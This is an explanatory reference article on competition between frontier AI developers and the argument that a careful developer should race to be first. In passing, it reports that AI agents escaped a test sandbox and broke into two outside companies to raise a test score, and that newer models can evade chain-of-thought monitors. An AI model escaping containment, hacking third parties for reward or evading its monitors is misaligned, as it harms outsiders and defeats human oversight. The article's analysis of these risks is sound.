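# Racing between AI developers and the claim that moving fast serves safety

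## The leading AI developers and what they are racing for

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can hold conversations, write software, help with scientific research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies compete for customers, money and researchers. Senior people at several of them also say publicly that the technology could escape human control and kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. People have long argued about whether competition between the companies makes that outcome more or less likely.

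### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The term includes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but not a firm that only builds a customer-service product on top of OpenAI's models.

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not its developers want it to. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Alignment is how well a system's behavior matches what its developers intend, and a very capable system can be poorly aligned. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that take many steps without a person approving each one) had left a locked test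 environment, reached the open internet and broken into two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The agents had the skill the test was meant to measure, but they used it in a way nobody had intended.

Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and calendar time that a developer devotes to making its systems safe. For example, a company uses all four when it holds back a finished model for a month so that fifty engineers can test it for deception.

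A safety framework is a developer's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's framework includes a "critical" level of cyber capability, and in September 2026 the company concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached that level. According to OpenAI, as reported by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Astra could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. It would need suitable tools and access, but not step-by-step human guidance.

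A developer's lead is how much earlier it reaches a given capability than its nearest rival. If one company's AI reaches a certain level of programming skill in March and its nearest rival's AI reaches it in May, the lead is two months.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then build even better ones. In its full form, no human takes part. OpenAI says the full form is not happening today, according to Business Standard, but that its agents already complete some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Both statements rest on the companies' own measurements.

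### How close the developers are

Five American companies matter most in December 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (which makes the Gemini models), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now also called SpaceXAI. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

The most convenient way to compare developers' models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from scores on many tests. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index was new, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the independent evaluator METR. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.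 On that trend, one point represents a little under a month of progress.

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 further leaders up to June 2026. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, led for 98 days. The count makes the contest look more hectic than it is, partly because Epoch AI treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one inside the margin of error. It also counts models rather than companies, which matter more for strategy. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months without a break.

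By late June 2026, two companies were tied at the top of the index and the others were six to twelve points behind, according to the scores Epoch AI published with that count.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Score | Points below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 |
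| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April 2026 | 148.9 | 12.4 |

The margins of error for the top two are almost the same (158 to 170 for OpenAI's model, 158 to 169 for Anthropic's), so the index doesn't show which is better. Gaps in such a table also partly reflect the time since each company's last big release. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, it scored less than a point below OpenAI's two-week-old GPT-5.3 Codex. By June it trailed by six points, because OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer flagships and Google had not.

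In late November, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level again at about 174, according to *AI*, a commentator's newsletter that cites the same index (Parekh, 2026). That is 13 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which was then about seven months old. The gain suggests a pace closer to 22 points a year than 14, though some of the difference may come from recalculation, because adding new tests to the index slightly shifts old scores. If the faster pace is real, a given gap in points now represents less time than it did in the spring.

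Parekh describes the frontier as a two-horse race, which fits the revenue figures better than it fits capability. On a second index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers in early September, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on that index, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released Carbon on the 10th, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. The Indian news site Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models in 2026 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta alone, twelve of them in the six weeks to 18 November.

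Some followers, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or eight points. This method favors the followers, because it counts a model as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the data. Requiring an outright higher score raises the lag to six months, and at a pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap equals nearly seven months. Epoch AI also suspects that the true gap is wider, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more to public tests and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate,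 from October, of six to seven months, but it covers only cyber capability.

The national gap looks similar. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported that China had nearly closed the performance gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index. These findings may both be right, because a gap of a few points on a test can look small and still take a follower half a year to close.

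### Three prizes

Technical priority means reaching a capability before anyone else. Some of its value is prestige. In September, for example, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The larger stake is that an early lead could compound. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, which includes AI research. The first developer with such a system could use it to build the next one while rivals were still catching up, and a lead of weeks might then grow much longer.

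Outsiders can't easily judge how likely that is. According to Globaia's summary of a METR assessment of AI research at Anthropic, dated 5 November, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and called the risk of still faster acceleration significant. This was a subjective estimate about one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its lead or to avoid spreading dangerous methods.

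The second prize is revenue and investment. Parekh reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in late November and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion, with each company worth around $1.2 trillion. Anthropic has committed to buy about $895 billion of computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion, each roughly eleven times the company's annual revenue. Such commitments make sense only for a company that expects to grow very fast for years, and investors have so far been willing to fund that expectation. Anthropic listed its shares in November in an offering worth about $93.5 billion and placed another $26 billion privately with seven firms, according to FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). One of the seven was Google, whose models compete directly with Claude.

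AI developers can't count on keeping the customers they win. Anthropic cut the list price of its top model by a fifth on 9 November, and eight days later OpenAI was charging the same price. Cheaper models add to the competition. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) argues that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A developer that stops improving can therefore expect to lose business both to other leading developers and to those that are behind but give their models away.

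The third thing they are racing for is national advantage. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. On this view, the winning country gains military and economic power over other states, and it matters little which American company supplies it.

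The competitors differ for each of the three prizes. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals for revenue and technical priority, but they are on the same side in the contest with China. The gaps between competitors also differ. A two-month delay could be several times longer than it would take for either company to lose first place among American developers, yet it is less than a third of the average American lead over China. A reason for haste that holds for one prize may therefore be weak for another, so it matters which prize a company's argument concerns.

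### What makes the contest a race

In a race, each competitor expects a large reward from being early, so it has reason to take less care in order to move faster, and much of the harm from carelessness falls on people outside the race. Ordinary competition, such as that between two makers of washing machines, differs on both points. A maker that releases a new model in May instead of March loses only two months of extra sales. If it skimps on testing to keep the March date, it bears most of the cost itself, through returns and lawsuits.

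How well AI fits the first point depends on the prize. The revenue figures are evidence against a winner-takes-all market. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and held the capability lead for almost a year, but by late 2026 Anthropic was earning more. No leading developer has failed because it was a few weeks behind. For technical priority, however, being early could be decisive if recursive self-improvement turns small leads into large ones, and nobody knows yet whether it does. But developers' behaviour depends on what they expect to happen. Axios reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed a petition on slowing AI development wrote that no company can ease off alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

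It is easier to show that most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test in which Hugging Face had no part. A real catastrophe would harm millions or billions of people, and no court could compensate them fully. The developers' own staff would be among the victims, so they have a stake in avoiding it. But they would bear only a small fraction of the total loss, while most of the gain from winning the race would go to their company and its shareholders.

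People inside the companies describe the danger more starkly than many outsiders do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, going by the dates Axios gives. Despite these warnings, and apart from some delays in 2026, their companies have neither stopped nor kept well back from the frontier. They argue that someone will build these systems in any case and that catastrophe is less likely if a careful developer gets there first, so moving fast is part of the protection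 against it.

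## The argument that a careful developer should get there first

### The founders' reasons

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought the leading AI research company DeepMind the year before. In June Altman sent a plan for an organisation that would try to build the first general AI, make safety "a first-class requirement" and spread the technology's power widely, which seemed to him the safest outcome. Musk replied, "Agree on all", and the organisation became OpenAI. Musk later sued it, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages that the lawsuit and OpenAI made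 public.

Altman and Musk objected mostly to the power Google might gain. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported that, according to two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, Musk feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". In the published emails from 2015 and early 2016, neither Altman nor Musk gave a technical reason to expect that Google's systems would be harder to control than their own.

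Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deployed untrustworthy ones. It concluded that people who put safety first had to work with the most capable models, because some dangers might appear only there. This argument is mainly about access for research. A passage in Anthropic's voice, quoted in December 2025 by kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, makes the comparison with rivals more plainly. In this second-hand version, the company is making "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others.

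Musk used the argument again in 2023, when he founded xAI as the safer alternative to OpenAI and Google, less than eight years after he helped to found OpenAI as the safer alternative to Google. In March he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the most advanced systems. In April he said he would launch a rival to Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, and by July he had started xAI, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported his explanation that AGI looked as if it was going to happen, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. He had also accused OpenAI and Google of developing AI without considering the risks to humans, according to the South China Morning Post.

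### Five premises

These founders had different rivals in mind, but their conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. The technology will come about as soon whether or not this developer takes part.
2. This developer can be first, or close to first.
3. Its systems would be safer than a rival's, so the world is better off if it reaches a capability first. This is a comparative safety claim.
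4. Its taking part does not speed up the others too much.
5. It will spend its lead on safety when that matters.

Altman dealt with the claim of inevitability in one sentence, while Katja Grace (2022) argued against it at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, listed valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone for reasons of safety or ethics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, without needing a treaty to stop them. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace added that if a system would probably kill its makers too,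 they have no selfish reason to build it, and good information might be enough to stop them.

Several of her best cases involve a regulator or a whole profession that held everyone back. A single company achieves much less by stepping aside, and less now than it would have in 2015. OpenAI and Anthropic are level at the front, so if either shut down, the other would carry on at the same level of capability. Inevitability is therefore a strong premise for arguing that one company shouldn't stop alone, but a weak one for arguing that they couldn't all slow down together.

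OpenAI looked unlikely to be first when it began. Musk told its staff on launch day that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". According to Fortune (2024), he later wrote that only Tesla, his car company, could even hope to rival Google, and that Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small but not zero. He was too pessimistic, since OpenAI took the capability lead without Tesla. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI, while Musk's own xAI has done worse.

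As more companies catch up with the leaders, each one's success does less to make a careful winner likely. A careful newcomer can greatly raise that chance if it faces one reckless rival, but not by much if it faces several close rivals. Defenders of the argument can answer that a developer close to first still influences how the others behave. That may be right, but a developer can have this influence by staying near the front, without winning.

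A more basic problem with the comparative safety claim is that a careful developer may not know how to build a safe system either. Grace pointed out that, on the usual account of the danger, superhuman AI agents will have unacceptable values and pursue them until humanity is gone. In that case, the good intentions of whoever switches them on matter very little. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, so the worry is more than theoretical. xAI's case at its launch was even weaker. Entrepreneur reported that Musk planned to build a "maximally curious" AI, which he expected to favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. But an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, as biologists do with mice.

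The best reply comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, a developer can be safer than its rivals without having solved alignment, and cutting the risk from 20% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Grace has heard another reply from friends, which is that even if both sides will probably fail, the rival may have worse values and may use a powerful AI to make them permanent. Neither reply shows that any particular developer is the safer one, and outsiders trying to judge that still depend heavily on what the developer tells them about itself.

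The early emails also count against the premise that a new entrant doesn't affect the others' pace. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind would make everyone on the team "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. OpenAI responded by raising each founding team member's salary by $100,000, according to a later message from Brockman. By February 2016 Musk was urging the founders to give the company a high sense of urgency and do whatever it took to hire the best people, or "get whipped by Deepmind". This bidding war for researchers shows how quickly one safety-minded newcomer made the contest more intense, though it doesn't prove that anyone built AI sooner.

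Anthropic recognized this problem and said that, in response, it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable. By its own account, it also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This is a real way to take part while adding less to the pressure.

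But the restraint depended on staying behind. A company that sets the standard, as Anthropic now does, can't follow a policy of releasing models that roughly match what the public already has. The founders had also helped speed up the field before Anthropic existed. The 2023 document credits members of the founding team with "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and with leading the work on OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that document, Matuschak objected that it didn't discuss how the company's actions would affect other developers. Amodei now concedes part of the point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

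The last premise is that the developer will slow down when it needs to. That is hard for a company that has raised money in order to be first. In December 2015 Altman wrote in a draft introduction to OpenAI that it could focus on benefiting humanity because it had no financial obligations. He had also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI later wrote that its nonprofit structure had to change to attract the capital its mission required. Its commitments to buy computing power have since made delay far more expensive. Matuschak similarly worried that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate.

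Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. Even a developer willing to use its lead to slow down may therefore act too late if it waits for clear signs of danger. It also needs to have a lead. If two companies are level, one that slows down for even a month will fall behind unless the other slows down too.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Axios.

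### When racing lowers the risk

In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, and Bob might go for it. Whether he should run depends on how much more careful he really is, how much running improves his chance of beating Bob, and how much it strains the ice. A simple condition, which is this reference's own illustration, puts the three together. Racing helps only if

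(gain in the chance of being first) × (rival's risk − own risk) > risk added by acceleration

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer's system comes first and 20% if its rival's does. Without racing, the careful developer has a 10% chance of being first, so the overall risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 19%. Racing raises its chance of being first to 50%, which lowers the overall risk to 15%. The 4-point benefit is the 40-point gain in the chance of being first multiplied by the 10-point difference in risk. If racing adds more than 4 points of risk by speeding up development, it makes catastrophe more likely than not racing would.

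Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Overall risk without racing | Overall risk with racing |
|---|---|---|
| The figures above, with no acceleration | 19% | 15% |
| Haste adds five points to each developer's risk | 19% | 20% |
| Racing raises the chance of being first by only 10 points | 19% | 18% |
| If the careful developer holds back, there is a one-in-four chance that nobody builds the system | 14% | 15% |

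In the case where haste adds five points, the world would have been better off if the careful developer had held back, even though that developer is still much safer than its rival and wins half the time. The last case shows that the argument depends heavily on how likely the technology is to come anyway. With these figures, a three-in-four chance is not quite enough to justify joining in.

Nobody knows the real values, and the developers who supply estimates have an interest in the result. The condition is still useful because it shows which numbers a developer would have to defend. For example, a developer's estimate of its own risk has to be for a system it builds while racing, which may be much riskier than one it builds with time to spare. Meeting the condition doesn't make the danger acceptable, because risks of 50% and 60% give the same 4-point benefit as risks of 10% and 20%.

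The condition also leaves out that a careful developer might make its rival safer. Grace included this in a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into capability. The careful side's chance of being first falls from 50% if it does no safety work to zero if it does only safety work, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival. In this example, the careful side should still go as slowly as possible by working only on safety, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

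Grace's example assumes that an unaligned AGI would have only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, so the result doesn't depend on extreme pessimism. But it requires the rival to use the safety research, which the rival might not do. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good, but offered them as evidence that the choice between going faster and going slower is much less obvious than people assume.

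### China as the rival

When the rival is a country, the argument becomes about political power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman has also said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI first, and a US congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI.

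"Safer" means something different here, because Amodei fears that an authoritarian state could use powerful AI to dominate other countries and make repression permanent. To do that, its engineers would have to keep the system under control. If they failed, it would matter much less which country had built it. The case for beating China is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is likely to succeed. Those who think it will probably fail have less reason to care who comes first and more reason to want everyone to slow down.

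Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written about race rhetoric since at least 2018, questions whether China is in this race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and that many of those who invoke China stand to gain from investment or looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives an example from Congress, where Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

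A claim isn't false just because people gain from it. Chinese developers do build strong models. But companies can compete hard without their government pursuing superintelligence as a route to dominance, and only that pursuit would justify the more alarming versions of the story. Repeating the story can also help make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. According to *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race carries risks beyond those of an actual race.

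Proof that China was racing wouldn't settle whether racing is a good idea, because people can race when it isn't in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't find out which by watching other cities haul theirs in.

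One version of the argument survives these objections. A long American halt would be dangerous if China kept developing AI and eventually overtook the United States, even if China isn't racing today. That is a reason for the United States not to stop alone for years, but a much weaker reason to avoid a delay of two or three months, because the American lead averages about seven months. The three-year gap in Amodei's comparison is about five times that lead. Export controls may also lengthen the lead without any American developer speeding up. Grace pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

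### What Amodei gave up in November 2026

Amodei's November essay distinguishes Anthropic's strategy from the argument critics usually attribute to the company. Anthropic uses "race to the top" to mean competition that pushes developers to copy one another's safety practices, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Under this strategy, Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible and use competition for staff and customers to spread them.

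Among companies, this strategy does not rely on the premise that the careful developer has to win. Amodei says it works to some extent for a developer that is behind, though less powerfully. The premise about using a lead also matters less, since safety practices can spread long before anyone nears a finish line. He keeps a modified version of the inevitability premise. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow it down. He still believes that careful developers can build AI safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He changes very little of the argument about competition between countries, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

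The figures from the earlier illustration show why a company might make this change. Suppose the careful developer doesn't race and keeps its 10% chance of being first, but its example leads the rival to cut its risk from 20% to 15%. The overall risk then falls from 19% to 14.5%, slightly below the 15% it would reach if the careful developer raced and caused no acceleration. If its example has that much effect, the careful developer does more good by staying out of the race, even if the rival gets there first.

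The changed argument relies on a claim that is harder to check. Amodei says that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. This is a counterfactual claim, and nobody can observe what would have happened had a developer slowed down or never existed. The pressure to go fast also remains. Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, so Anthropic still has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to want first place.

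## The arguments from research access, example and gradual progress

A developer can also defend working at the frontier without claiming that it has to beat a worse rival. Some safety research may be possible only on the newest models. A careful company's example may lead rivals to improve their own safety practices. Steady progress now may prevent a more sudden jump in capabilities later, and capable AI may eventually do much of the safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used several of these arguments. They are all reasons to have a capable model, but a developer needs a further argument to show that they are reasons to have the most capable one.

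### Safety research on the newest models

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 strategy statement, Altman wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He didn't say which work he meant, but a likely reason is that weak models can't show some of the faults that strong models have. For example, researchers can't find out whether a model would launch a cyberattack against orders if it can't write a working one, and a model can't behave well only in tests if it can't tell them from ordinary use.

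This justifies staying at the front only if it produces safety results that researchers couldn't have obtained from a model some months older, and if those results make later systems safer. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra contains a result that meets at least the first condition. One of the company's main safeguards is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors when testers told them to try, although Astra was less likely overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Researchers couldn't have learned this from an older model, because it concerns how the newest one differs. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summarises why Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder still.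 Models now mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning out.

Working at the frontier can also give a developer early warning of new capabilities. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI got the first results that made him confident it could train models to reason at scale. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, partly wondering how to alert people to what was coming. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, more than a year later. Such a warning protects people outside the company only if the company shares it.

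Other safety research needs much less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that correct faults such as deception and flattery. In the main experiments, the agents corrected small open-weight models. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two months before. An outside group could have done this work as a paying customer. Another experiment used a copy of Opus 4.8 saved before most of its alignment training, which only Anthropic could have supplied. Even for that experiment, the researchers needed a company's cooperation more than the most capable model.

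The argument is also partly circular, since the finding about Astra's reasoning matters now mainly because a developer has already built a model at that level. A defender can answer that someone else would soon have built one and might not have looked for the problem or published it. That answer depends on the premise that such models are inevitable.

With open-weight models, researchers can study the internals of a system about as strong as the best one of six months earlier, without any company's help. That delay matters because a fix could arrive several models after the one that needed it. This is a good reason for a careful developer to stay within a few months of the frontier, or for the leading developers to give outside researchers access to their models. It isn't a reason to be first or to sell the model. Anthropic showed in 2022 that a developer can build a model without selling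 it, when it kept the first Claude for research. Developers could strengthen their case by repeating their main safety experiments on models six and twelve months old and publishing where the results differ.

### The race to the top

Amodei expects Anthropic's example to influence the whole industry in several ways. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help society oversee the industry. His most specific example is recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

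The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and companies already pay heavily to keep them. A rival may be able to win some back by copying a safety practice for less than higher salaries would cost. But only Amodei vouches for the effect, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to fit its culture, which gives them a reason to cite its safety practices as a reason for joining. Rivals may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits, though Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. Better evidence would be testimony from a rival's staff that their company changed a practice because it was losing people.

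The publication dates of safety frameworks offer a test of these arguments. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in the first half of 2024. Meta published its framework seventeen months after Anthropic. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared such frameworks to early versions of a software product, which a company releases unfinished and then improves. He noted that Google DeepMind had called its own framework exploratory. He defended this approach because fully mature risk management could take decades, but he also thought the companies could be revising their frameworks faster and more companies could be taking part.

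So the practice did spread, but slowly by the industry's standards. The median stay in first place for capability was about seven weeks, so the lead could change hands ten times in seventeen months. It is also unclear how much competition caused the spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies had promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, which suggests that it was meeting the deadline rather than responding to a loss of recruits. OpenAI's quick response is better evidence for Amodei's argument, although OpenAI might have written a framework without Anthropic's example.

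Two cases from 2026 moved faster. Amodei says that Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI began publishing measurements of how much its own research AI agents were doing, and by November, in the second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), it was welcoming similar work from several other organisations. OpenAI can evidently set an example too, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, which gave every company and government a new reason to act. A developer also gives up far less by adopting either practice than by holding back a finished model, so these cases don't show that rivals will copy a precaution that requires a larger sacrifice.

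Even if the race to the top works as Amodei describes, pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer acts safely. Competition deals well with faults that customers notice and complain about, such as an unreliable model, but customers don't notice a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe. A single careless developer can be enough to cause one. Suppose four developers each run a 2% risk of disaster and a fifth runs a 10% risk, all independent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 17%. If the four careful developers eliminated their own risk, a 10% chance would remain. Critics conclude that the race to the top also needs rules that raise the minimum standard for everyone.

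Amodei agrees with much of this. Most of his November essay is about legislation, which he wants mainly to set a minimum standard. Voluntary practices may help by showing legislators what companies can do. On this reading, companies learn through competition which precautions are workable, and the law makes companies that lag behind adopt them.

Mowshowitz's main objection would apply even if a good law passed. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example draws rivals into both races. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. Amodei concedes that the strategy still works from second place, and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could keep most of the benefit from there while speeding up the field less. Amodei answers that a leader has more influence in raising others' standards, and that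 Anthropic's record validates the strategy as a whole.

Nobody has measured that extra force, but the history of safety frameworks suggests it may be small. OpenAI held the capability lead when Anthropic published the first framework, and OpenAI copied it within three months. The best-documented success of the race to the top therefore came from a company that was behind.

### Gradual progress and unused computing power

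In the 2023 OpenAI statement, Altman also argued for releasing a series of steadily stronger systems. He wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it while mistakes would still do fairly little harm. As first published, the statement also said that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. This was partly because developers might find it easier to coordinate, and partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning existing computing power that a new kind of AI could use at once.

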